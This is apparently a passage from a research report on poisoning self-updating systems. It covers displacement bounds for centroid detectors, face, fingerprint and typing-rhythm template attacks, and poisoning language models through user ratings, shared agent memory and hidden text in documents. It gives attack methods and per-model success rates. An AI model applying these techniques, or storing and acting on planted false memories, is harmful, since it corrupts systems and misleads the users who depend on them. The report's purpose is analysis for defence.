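The system stores a centre c, computed from n samples. It accepts a new sample x if x lies within a fixed distance r of the centre, and it learns from everything it accepts, so the acceptance threshold and the update threshold are the same. After an accepted sample, the centre moves by the rule given earlier for averaged templates:

c' = c + (x − c)/n

The attacker wants the system to accept a particular target that now lies outside the radius, such as a picture of the attacker's own face. Progress towards it is the displacement D:

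D = (distance the centre has moved in the direction of the target)/r

A target that starts three radii from the centre comes within reach when D = 2, because it then lies exactly one radius away.

Any sample has the form c + b, where b is the step from the centre c to the sample. If b is longer than r, the system rejects the sample. Otherwise, the centre moves by b/n. The centre moves furthest towards the target when b has length r and points straight at the target, so the attacker's best sample lies on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the target. This sample raises D by 1/n.

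If n = 10, r = 1, the centre is at (0, 0) and the target is at (3, 0), a sample at (1, 0) moves the centre 0.1 toward the target. A sample at (0.5, 0) moves it only 0.05. A sample at (0.5, 0.87) is also on the edge, but it moves the centre only 0.05 toward the target because it also moves it sideways. Each accepted sample also moves the edge forward, so the attacker can place the next one further out. The gain from each step doesn't depend on where the centre is, so taking the best single step every time is also the best long-run plan.

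### Keeping every sample or only a fixed number

In a gallery that keeps everything, each new sample counts for less than the one before. The first attack sample has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack samples,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds because each term 1/m is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between m − 1 and m, and those areas add up to the logarithm. Turned around, the bound gives the number of samples the attacker needs:

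i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

This grows exponentially with the distance. Barreno and colleagues gave the same bound.

If the system instead gives every new sample the same weight 1/n, each attack sample adds the same amount, and

D = i/n

With n = 10 and D = 2, the attacker needs 20 samples against the fixed window. For the growing gallery, the bound gives at least 64 samples, and adding up the exact terms gives 68. The next table shows how the gap depends on the distance, again with n = 10.

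| Displacement needed | Fixed window | Growing gallery, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 5 | 7 |
| 1 radius | 10 | 18 |
| 2 radii | 20 | 64 |
| 3 radii | 30 | 191 |
| 5 radii | 50 | 1,475 |

The exponential protection matters only for distant targets. An attacker who already looks much like the owner needs only a small displacement, and the growing gallery offers hardly any more protection against that.

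#### Which old sample the system removes

The exact result D = i/n holds for a window that "drops the average", meaning that the system removes one n-th of the old centre's weight instead of a particular sample. Removing a random sample gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest sample is the more natural choice for a system that has to keep up with change, but Kloft and Laskov point out that it is no safer.

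A window that drops its oldest sample is easier to move than one that drops the average. The oldest samples lie furthest from the target, so removing one also moves the centre towards the target. If all ten enrolled samples lie at the original centre, 13 attack samples are enough for D = 2. In a long attack, each sample moves the centre about 2/(n + 1) radii, which for a large window is nearly twice as far as when the window drops the average.

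To slow an attacker, a designer might remove the stored sample most similar to the new one, which keeps the gallery varied. Kloft and Laskov computed the attacker's best single step against this rule and simulated 500 attack samples against a window of 100. The attacker's progress was still linear. With two numbers per sample, it was about as slow as against a growing gallery, but with a hundred it was faster than i/n. Face matchers describe each face with a hundred numbers or more, although many of those numbers vary together.

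#### Updating in batches

When a system updates in batches, a single batch can move the centre by at most one radius, however many samples it contains, because every sample had to pass the test in place before the update. Barreno and colleagues showed that the attacker must then weigh speed against effort, since samples added early enlarge the gallery and make its centre harder to move later.

If a growing gallery starts with ten samples, their argument implies that an attacker with only three updates needs 260 samples to reach D = 2, in batches of 20, 60 and 180. With ten updates, the attacker needs at least 84 samples in total. Infrequent updates therefore protect a growing gallery, but not a window of ten that each batch refills completely, because two batches of ten still move the window by two radii.

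### Adapting to the owner and resisting an attacker

Keeping every sample has a drawback, because a growing gallery is slow to learn for the same reason that it is hard to attack. Suppose the owner's appearance changes once and permanently, but by little enough that the system still accepts the new samples. The table shows how many of the owner's samples it takes to move the centre 90% of the way to the new appearance, and how many attack samples it takes to move the centre by two radii.

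| Design | Owner's samples to follow 90% of a change | Attack samples for D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Fixed window of 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,000 |
| Growing gallery that already holds 1,000 | 9,000 | at least 6,390 |

Both numbers depend on the weight of a new sample, so they rise and fall together. Barreno and colleagues describe the same tension in learning systems generally. A system that relies more on what it knew beforehand gives an attacker less influence but also adapts less. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov consider the growing gallery's guarantee of little practical use. They suggest a large fixed window as a compromise, but this only slows the attack. An attacker who controls all the data will eventually succeed against any fixed window.

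### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

A system in ordinary use also keeps receiving the owner's samples, and this changes the outcome much more than the choice of window does. Let v be the probability that the next sample comes from the attacker. The other samples come from the owner, and their average lies at the original centre.

An attack sample pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii, wherever it is. An honest sample pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger the further the centre has moved. Together,

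expected D after the next sample = D + [v − (1 − v)D]/n

The push and the pull balance when v = (1 − v)D, which gives

D = v/(1 − v)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement rises towards this value and never exceeds it. An attacker who supplies 5% of the samples can expect to move the centre by about 0.05 radii, even with unlimited time. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is one radius. The path towards the limit is

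expected D after i samples = [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i] × v/(1 − v)

where i now counts all samples, honest ones included.

The limit doesn't depend on the window size n, so a larger window delays the attacker without changing how far the attacker eventually gets on average. At v = 5%, the expected displacement reaches half its limit after seven samples with a window of ten, and after about 730 with a window of 1,000.

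The window does affect how far a single run can stray from the average. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance and showed that it shrinks to zero for large windows and long attacks. But for a window of ten and v = 5%, their bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.24 radii, several times the expected displacement. For a window of 1,000 it allows about 0.02. Most of this deviation comes from the ordinary scatter of the honest samples. An attacker needs the centre to have moved far enough at only one moment, so the guarantee is considerably weaker for a personal gallery of ten pictures than for a network monitor that averages thousands of requests.

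### When the system starts to refuse honest samples

The derivation assumes that the system learns from every honest sample, however far the centre has moved. A real system would reject the honest samples farthest from the target, which pull the centre back hardest.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the honest samples are spread evenly along a line from one radius behind the original centre to one radius in front of it. At displacement D, the system refuses a share D/2 of them. If one works out the average, the pull per honest sample falls from D to

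D(2 − D)/4

This peaks at a quarter when D = 1 and falls to zero at D = 2, where the system no longer accepts anything from the owner. With v = 5%, the centre now settles at about 0.11 radii, twice the earlier limit. If the attacker supplies more than 20% of the samples, the pull is too weak at every distance to stop the centre from moving away without limit.

Kloft and Laskov close this gap with a cap on false alarms. If the system would refuse more than a share α of honest samples, it restores a safe earlier state and the attack has failed. They proved that, with this rule,

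expected D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)]/[(1 − v)(1 − α)]

The cap appears twice because refusing honest samples does two kinds of harm. The system loses some of the samples that would pull the centre back, and those that remain lean towards the attacker's side. With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the system never refused an honest sample. With α = 2.5%, it rises to 0.080. The proof also assumes that honest samples are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the line of attack, and that somebody can measure the false-alarm rate, which is itself a practical problem.

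### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random and added 69 attack requests generated with 20 real exploits. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius so that 0.1% of normal requests would raise an alarm. Biometric researchers later tested the bounds on faces.

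In the first test, the attacker controlled all the data and the system kept 250 requests, removing the one nearest to each new request. The attacker couldn't submit the ideal sample, since few combinations of numbers correspond to a request that a computer can send, so Kloft and Laskov approximated it using pieces of real requests. Progress was about half as fast as i/n, but still linear, and every exploit succeeded after the attacker replaced between 2% and 35% of the stored requests.

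For an attacker with a limited share, the bound can be turned around to give the smallest share that could succeed:

v = D/(1 + D)

The exploits were 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so the attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of all traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks with the nearest and the furthest exploit.

| Exploit | Distance outside the radius | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
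|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are surprisingly accurate, given that the real data need not satisfy the symmetry assumption. Supplying 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive, but on a small site or one person's phone it might take only a few attempts a day. All 20 exploits needed a displacement below 0.2 radii, and at those distances a growing gallery offers almost no extra protection. With 1,000 stored requests, the furthest exploit would take about 180 attack samples against a fixed window and about 200 against a growing gallery.

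### What the bounds assume

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, so the bounds still hold when they are false. Kloft and Laskov let the attacker know the algorithm and its exact state at every moment, and submit any sample at all. A real attacker will usually know less and have less choice. The other assumptions favour the defender:

- The system starts from clean data. If impostor samples were in the gallery at enrolment, the displacement doesn't start at zero.
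- The radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov warn that a system that learned its own radius would give attackers a second thing to poison. The traditional self-update algorithm does exactly this when it recomputes its threshold from the changed gallery.
- The attacker can add samples but can't edit or delete stored ones.
- The attacker's share stays at v, and each sample has the same chance of being an attack. Someone who steals a phone supplies all of its samples, and the limit v/(1 − v) then disappears.
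- Honest samples come independently from a fixed source whose average is the original centre, and nothing the system does influences that source.

The last assumption matters most, because the honest samples pull the centre back. The first half fails when the owner ages, since the source then moves and the template should follow. The second half is fairly safe for a face, because changes to the template don't change the face, but it is much less safe for an agent whose future training data include its own earlier work.

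Newer theory covers more complicated learners but keeps this assumption. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes guarantees for systems that learn from one item at a time while an attacker watches and adapts. Each item has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution of honest data. The setting is meant to cover cases such as a large population of users giving feedback, a few of whom are hostile. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) instead limits how many tasks' data the attacker can alter and how large each alteration can be. With a defence that checks tasks against one another, its learner converges if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. This requirement is stronger than a constant v, because the attacked share of the tasks must keep shrinking.

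### An extension to systems that learn from their own output

The following extension of Kloft and Laskov's model is original to this report. It replaces part of the honest data with material that the system produced itself.

Let g be the share of data from an independent source that averages to the original centre. The attacker supplies a share v, as before. The rest, 1 − v − g, is the system's own output, centred on its current state. An attack sample pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii and an independent sample pulls it back by D/n on average. The system's own output does neither, because it lies on average where the centre already is. So

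expected D after the next sample = D + (v − gD)/n

and the expected displacement tends to v/g. If the system produces none of its own data, g equals 1 − v and the earlier limit returns. If g is zero, nothing pulls the centre back. The expected displacement is then iv/n after i samples and grows without limit.

The table assumes v = 1%. The middle column assumes independent data are always included. The last column assumes they must first pass the system's own test, and uses the earlier example of honest samples spread evenly along a line.

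| Independent share g | Limit if independent data always get in | Limit if the system can refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 radii | 0.04 radii |
| 10% | 0.1 radii | 0.23 radii |
| 1% | 1 radius | none |
| 0.5% | 2 radii | none |
| 0% | none | none |

The attacker's share is the same in every row, but the amount of independent data to oppose it varies. In this example, once g falls below four times v, there is no limit to how far an attacker can move a system that can reject independent data. An operator who watched only the attacker's share would consider all five systems equally safe.

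A low g also makes the attack slow. The system's own output dilutes the attacker's samples but does not reverse any of the displacement they cause. With n = 10 and g = 0.5%, the expected displacement takes about 1,400 samples to reach one radius, and only about 14 of those come from the attacker.

Research on generative models has reached similar conclusions, although it measures different things. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) summarises findings that continually including real data keeps an image generator from drifting too far from its starting point, which corresponds to g above zero. Findings on model collapse in text are similar. For g = 0, *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model trained only on its own output, with no signal independent of its current state, cannot systematically gain information about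 what it is meant to learn. In one of its examples, a model that judged other models' answers had to infer the grading criteria itself. Its judgments got worse even though the answers stayed the same, because its criteria had drifted.

The least realistic part of the extension is that the system's own output is neutral. Suppose it lies on average h radii to one side of the current centre, always in the same direction. The displacement then tends to

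[v + (1 − v − g)h]/g

Without an attacker, this comes to 0.99 radii when g = 1% and h = 0.01. A bias of 0.01 radii in the system's own work therefore does as much damage as an attacker who supplies 1% of the data. The language model that retrained on its own majority votes ended up answering "1" to every problem, which suggests that such shared biases are common.

An attacker can also create the bias by influencing which outputs the system keeps. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated this with an image generator repeatedly retrained on a selection of its own pictures. The pictures scored higher on people's real preferences over successive rounds when the selection followed those preferences, but the scores fell when attackers distorted the selection.

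The extension also leaves out chance. With g = 0, the centre wanders even if nobody attacks and the output has no bias, because nothing corrects the accumulated scatter. If the output varies by half a radius around the centre, a window of ten will typically have strayed by about one radius after 400 samples. A single centre is also a crude picture of an agent. A language model has billions of weights, its mistakes don't all lie along one line, and no fixed radius separates what it accepts from what it rejects. The formula v/g can't predict how far a real agent would move, but it does show that the agent's operator would need to know how much of the training data comes from a source the agent cannot influence.

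## Poisoning attacks shown on biometric systems and on learning language models

Kloft and Laskov's bounds describe an ideal attacker who can submit any sample. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) at the University of Cagliari simulated the same attack on pictures of faces. The attacker claims to be someone else and shows the camera a series of fake faces printed on paper. Each accepted picture moves the victim's template a little closer to the attacker's face, until the attacker can get in without a printout.

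### The first attacks on face templates

The dataset had 60 webcam pictures of each of 40 people, taken in two sessions about two weeks apart. Each template was the average of ten pictures. The team set the acceptance threshold so that about 1% of other people's pictures would pass, and the update threshold so that none would. Each person attacked all 39 others, giving 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. The attacker knew the victim's template, both thresholds and the update rule. The victim supplied no pictures during the attack.

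The system turns distance into a matching score:

score = 1/(1 + distance)

An update threshold θ therefore lets it learn from any sample within a radius d = 1/θ − 1. If the attacker's face lies at distance L from the victim's template, replacing the template completely takes at least

- nL/d samples with a fixed window
- n(e^(L/d) − 1) samples with a growing gallery

These are Kloft and Laskov's bounds with L/d as the displacement. (The paper prints θ where d belongs in these formulas, but L has to be divided by the radius.)

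With the fixed window, most attacks took 10 to 20 samples. Since n was 10, most attackers' faces must have been only one to two radii from the victim's template. Attacks on the growing gallery took many more samples, as the bound predicts. Halving the number of pictures in the template halved the attack samples needed against either design.

An attacker can benefit from a poisoning attack before it is complete. After five samples against the fixed window, the chance that the system accepted the attacker's ordinary face had risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20%, while the owner got in about as often as before. After ten samples, the attacker's chance was close to 50% for most victims, and the system was accepting the attacker more often than the owner. False acceptances rose more slowly with the growing gallery, but still noticeably after a few samples.

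The strict update threshold hindered the owners more than the attackers. It was so strict that the system never updated most people's templates with their own new pictures. The attacker knew the threshold and could choose each sample to pass it. A stricter threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps and use more samples, but it can't keep out someone who can make each sample similar enough to pass.

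These numbers come from an old, simple face matcher that refused several owners more than half the time even without an attack. The attacker also knew far more than a real one would. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attack still worked with several templates per person, different matchers and a less informed attacker. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example with only one attacker and one victim. The attacker didn't know the victim's template but had a similar picture, such as one from a social network. Replacing the template took more samples than with full knowledge, but about halfway through, the attacker already had a high chance of getting in.

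### Attacks limited to what a camera can see

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) point out in *Biometric Backdoors* that an attacker who can fool the camera with a printed face has little reason to poison the system, because a printout of the victim's face would get them in at once. They therefore allowed their attacker only changes in appearance that a person could wear and a camera could pick up. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and knew the system's neural network and update rule, but not which pictures it had stored.

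Lovisotto and colleagues tested three deep face networks on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. With the matching methods they tried, the networks had equal error rates between 0.9% and 3.0%, making them much more accurate than the matcher in the 2012 study. The gallery started with ten pictures, and the system added every accepted sample and removed nothing. They used the same threshold for accepting a sample and learning from it because current products generally do. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary pictures.

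The table compares two ways of matching. Centroid matching measures the distance to the average of the gallery, and nearest-sample matching measures the distance to the closest stored picture.

| Matching | Network | Success after 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | FaceNet | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Centroid | VGG16 | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| Centroid | ResNet-50 | 2% | 20% | 97% |
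| Nearest sample | FaceNet | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Nearest sample | VGG16 | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| Nearest sample | ResNet-50 | 38% | 95% | 96% |

Nearest-sample matching is much weaker than centroid matching because one gallery sample close to the attacker's face is enough for a match, whatever the other ten pictures look like. With centroid matching, the same sample counts for one eleventh of the average. Giving recent samples more weight also helped the attacker. After three samples, it raised the success rate against centroid matching from 9–20% to 55–86%.

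#### When the attacker doesn't know the network

The success rate after ten samples fell to around 15% when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a different network from the system's. It varied between 5% and 30% depending on the two networks. Most failures happened because the system never accepted the prepared samples. Very few attacks ran out of steps after getting samples accepted.

Even this figure is somewhat favorable to the attacker, because the researchers estimated which samples would pass using a rule they had fitted to the target system. A real attacker without access to that system would have to guess. However, the researchers did not use the best available methods for attacking unknown networks, which they expected to raise the rate.

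All the tests used photographs, so nobody had to stand in front of a phone in disguise. When the attacker knew the network, about four in five of the samples chosen with the fitted rule passed, which suggests that getting the system to learn ten samples would take perhaps a dozen tries. A real attacker would need access to the phone and a new disguise for each try, and would have to avoid a run of failures, because Face ID asks for the passcode after five failed attempts. Such an attack seems feasible for a partner or a colleague, but much less so for a thief.

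### Replacing the owner's record and adding to it

In the tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the owner would have noticed almost nothing. The false rejection rate barely changed during the attack, and the system didn't accept strangers other than the attacker much more often. By contrast, Lovisotto and colleagues report that in the 2013 study by Biggio and colleagues, the system rejected more than 40% of the owner's attempts after five attack samples and more than 90% after ten.

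They attribute the difference mainly to two design choices. The earlier system kept only the latest five pictures, so five attack samples pushed out all of the owner's. The later system started with ten pictures and kept them all, so the attacker's samples were added to the owner's without replacing them, and the system came to accept both the owner and the attacker.

With nearest-sample matching and a fixed threshold, adding a picture cannot make the system refuse the owner. Every picture that matched before is still stored, so the accepted region can only grow.

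With centroid matching, the attack moves the template, but the owner can usually still get in. Adding ten attack samples to ten pictures moves the centre by at most 0.67 radii, by the sum given earlier for a growing gallery. Suppose one of the owner's new pictures lies 0.7 radii from the old centre, at right angles to the direction of the attack. Its distance from the new centre is at most √(0.7² + 0.67²), or about 0.97 radii, so it still passes. Deep networks describe faces with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a great many directions are at right angles to any one attack. Pictures that differ from the average in the direction opposite to the attack would fail, but there may be few of them.

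This gives the growing gallery a drawback that the displacement bounds don't show. An attacker needs more samples to move it, but a successful attack is harder to notice. If a phone keeps refusing its owner, the owner will probably enrol again, which deletes the attacker's samples. With a growing gallery, the owner can still get in easily and has no reason to enrol again, so the attacker keeps access.

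#### Locking the owner out

In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-updating fingerprint system to lock out its users. The rate at which it accepted the rightful owners fell by 42.86% on average. The attack starts from the victim's own fingerprint template, which phones normally keep in protected storage, so it needs more access than an attacker would usually have.

#### Typing rhythm

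The best-known attack on typing rhythm is frog-boiling, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice slowly warming water. Wang (2020) describes a version that combines slow changes with some random variation so that no single sample stands out. Giot and colleagues report that in an earlier test by Wang and others, the equal error rates of several typing-rhythm systems rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%. An equal error rate above 50% means that the system refuses the owner and accepts others more than half the time, so the template matches somebody else better than its owner.

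Giot and colleagues consider the attack realistic but think the figures overstate the danger, because the systems tested learned from every sample they accepted and a better update rule would let in fewer samples. This objection is fair when attackers don't know the rule, but weaker when they know the update threshold, since the 2012 face attack got past a very strict one. It is also weaker for the products that Lovisotto and colleagues describe, which learn from every sample they accept.

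#### Poisoning at enrolment

An attacker with access to the enrolment data needs even fewer samples. *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding one specially made image to the training data undermined a login system built on FaceNet. An attacker with this access doesn't have to get the sample accepted, which is the hardest part of attacking a deployed system.

### Poisoning a language model through its users' ratings

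If a language model keeps learning after release, an attacker can target it through the channels open to every user, such as the rating buttons under an answer. In most earlier work on poisoning human feedback, the attacker could do more than an ordinary user. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) credits Rando and Tramèr with first demonstrating, in 2023, that bad feedback can corrupt the reward model used in training, but notes that their attack may have needed an impractical amount of bad feedback.

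In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers, so the model has to produce the answer the attacker wants before the attacker can reward it. This was a small obstacle. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 gave that answer 43% of the time, and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers then tested the model by making it choose between the attacker's answer and a true or safe one, and by letting it write freely.

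| Attacker's aim | Attacker's answer chosen before | Chosen after | Appears in free writing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Only with far more poisoned data |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Only with far more poisoned data |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The figures of 51% and 53% are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that the model lost its preference for the right answer more than it learned the wrong one. In free writing, which is how people use these models, the false facts mostly didn't appear at all. They appeared in only 16% of answers even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings. The insecure code is more worrying, because the model used it in most of its free answers after about 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make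 a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of forced choices and 5% of free answers. This effect is much smaller than in the main results, although the paper calls them comparable. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so an operator relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

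#### The number of ratings mattered more than their share

For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

This result is compatible with Kloft and Laskov's limit, under which an attacker who supplies 1% of the samples can barely move the centre, because that limit assumes that every honest sample pulls the same centre back. People's ratings of recipes and holiday plans don't correct a false statement about a stock index. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that ordinary feedback mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions. The attack therefore depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on the targeted subject, which could be close to 100% if the subject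 is obscure.

#### How realistic the rating attack is

One person could give a few hundred ratings, and several accounts could give thousands. It is less certain how a company would use them. The experiment trained directly on unfiltered ratings, but commercial developers may filter them or use them more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models improved over repeated releases, reports that a production team found ratings unsuitable for direct training. For example, people tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. The team used models of these ratings only to add an extra score when ranking candidate answers, which would give an attacker less influence. But OpenAI included thumbs-up data in the reward for the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, so at least one company has used ratings in a way that is more exposed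 to attack.

#### Agents that rate things themselves

In *The Like Trap* (2026), language models acted as users of a recommendation system that showed them posts similar to those they had liked. The attacker could only publish posts, and used 200 of them to lead the agents in five stages from harmless material towards the attacker's target. The agents liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the final stage appeared mainly after that. This is frog-boiling, using likes instead of typing samples. The attack changes what the agent is shown without changing the model's weights, so its effect may be easier to reverse.

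#### A case where the poison didn't stick

Some agents turn feedback into written rules, or skills, and keep those that do well on a validation set. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) tested an attacker who could alter the reference answers used as feedback. On tasks with short text answers, poisoning 10 of 100 examples put the attacker's exact instruction into a lasting skill in one of four variants. In two others, the model that wrote the rules mentioned the trigger but left out the instruction. In the fourth, the rule failed validation on clean data. In a more structured setting where the agent used tools, the attack failed before anything was stored. The four short-answer variants were run with a single random seed, so one in four is not a reliable success rate. They do show that a system can write a rule from poisoned feedback without keeping the harmful part.

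### Poisoning an agent's memory

Memory attacks need no training. Early ones, such as AgentPoison, made the strong assumption that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. Later studies looked for ways to reach the memory through ordinary use of the agent.

#### Asking questions of an agent with shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by someone who can only send requests, like any other user. It works on agents that keep one memory for all their users. In a hospital, for example, the attacker wants the agent to retrieve a misleading record when a doctor asks about patient A, and so return patient B's data.

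The researchers tested three agents, which handled medical records, online shopping and exam questions, with nine pairs of victim and target in each setting. They used 10 or 15 attack requests for each pair and sent several versions of each request, so the attacker probably sent 60 to 90 messages per pair. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the malicious record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim then went wrong. This failure rate ranged from 57.0% for one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent running GPT-4o. Performance on other medical and shopping requests hardly changed, but the exam agent's performance fell by 10 percentage points.

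The shopping agent saved only work that its user considered successful, but this didn't help because the attacker was the user during the attack. The medical and exam agents saved everything.

#### A re-test with correct records in place

The agents that Dong and colleagues attacked had at most four records in memory before the experiment began. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the medical attack with and without earlier records in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). The attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B when the memory started empty. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

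This large drop comes from a re-test that was much smaller than the original. It tried 50 wordings, but used only one pair of patients and two attack messages per trial. It also matched requests by spelling, while Dong and colleagues mainly matched them by meaning. The defence was also weaker when the agent read more records. After four attack messages, the attack's success rate rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records per request instead of three. The Llama agent had stored nearly all the malicious records even when it never acted on them, so they could still do harm if someone later changed the retrieval settings.

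Dong and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. When they raised the number of ordinary requests, none of which concerned the victim, from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database but stayed above 80% on the other and in the shop. The researchers suspect that requests in the first database are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so correct records about other patients crowded out the malicious ones. As with ratings, honest data seem to protect an agent only where they compete with the attacker's data for the same request. A hospital's agent might have many records about a frequent patient and none about a new one.

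The attack also needs a memory shared between users. Some products offer one, including Anthropic's managed agents. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account or find another way to reach that memory.

#### One document is enough

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) shows another attack, in which the attacker needs to control only a document or web page that the victim asks the assistant to read. The attacker never talks to the assistant and needs no shared memory. Hidden text in the document or page causes the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain address. The memory stays unused until a later conversation makes it relevant.

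The researchers tested 500 false memories about preferences, beliefs and conversation style, and 200 that would change an agent's actions. The table shows how often each assistant stored them after a single reading when it managed its own memory. The last column shows how often an agent acted on one of those 200 after retrieving it for a related task.

| Model | Stored false preference or belief | Stored false memory about actions | Acted on it in a related task |
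|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better than the others at refusing to store the dangerous memories, but it still acted on most of those it retrieved. Every model's assistant stored fewer false memories when a separate program decided what to remember, and the range for false preferences and beliefs fell to 13.6%–86.4%.

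The attack has to pass all three stages to do harm. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, the full attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0% to 73.9% of related cases and agents' actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. It succeeded on unrelated tasks at most 5% of the time. The false memory is therefore hard to discover by accident, because the assistant behaves normally until the subject comes up.

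This attack is the most realistic of those demonstrated on language models, since the attacker needs so little and the assistants are commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried it by hand on the public websites, where it planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases with both ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 with Kimi. They picked these cases from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but don't measure how often the attack would succeed. The later tasks, in which agents acted on the memories, were simulations.

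A face system rejects a sample that is too far from the template, so an attacker has to shift the template in small steps. The assistants had no similar check comparing a new memory with what they had already stored about the user, so the attacker did not need to work gradually.

#### Differences between memory systems

Other attacks would fail against simple defences. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, because it requires the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Deleting duplicates would stop this attack.

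*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoning on several memory systems and found that it affected all of them. On one measure of how far the poison changed later behavior, Graphiti and Mem0 stayed below 8%, while A-MEM and Memora exceeded 20%. Mem0 stored fewer of the poisoned entries, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some of the attacker's wording. Poison introduced halfway through a series of tasks, when the memory already held earlier sessions, still worked but had less effect than poison introduced at the start. The re-test of MINJA found an effect in the same direction but of a different size.

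*MemoryDojo* also found traces of the poison in memories other than the original. A malicious instruction repeated across several memories can look like an established requirement, which gives the agent more reason to follow it. The attacker has deliberately started error reinforcement, and deleting the original memory would not undo it.

An attacker may not need a record that looks malicious. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack called EvoBreak, in which an agent learns from several individually harmless tasks and the lessons it stores are dangerous only in combination. Reviewing those lessons one at a time would not reveal the danger.

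## Where the comparison between templates and agents holds and where it fails

Templates and agents can fail in similar ways for different reasons, so a bound proved for one need not hold for the other. Applying the biometric results to an agent rests on six premises:

1. Acceptance supplies the label that the system learns from.
2. A fact outside the system settles whether the acceptance was right.
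3. Honest data do not depend on the system.
4. Someone can measure how far the system has moved.
5. Damage stays with one user.
6. The learner does not adjust its behavior to the way its trainers score it.

All six premises are roughly true of a face template on a personal phone. Few agents meet them all, and which ones fail depends on the agent's design.

### Acceptance as the label

A self-updating template labels its own data, as does a language model trained on the answers it gives most often or an agent that saves whatever it judges to be a success. But many commercial agents get their labels from users or tests. One could argue that these agents are ordinary supervised learners and that the biometric work is barely relevant to them.

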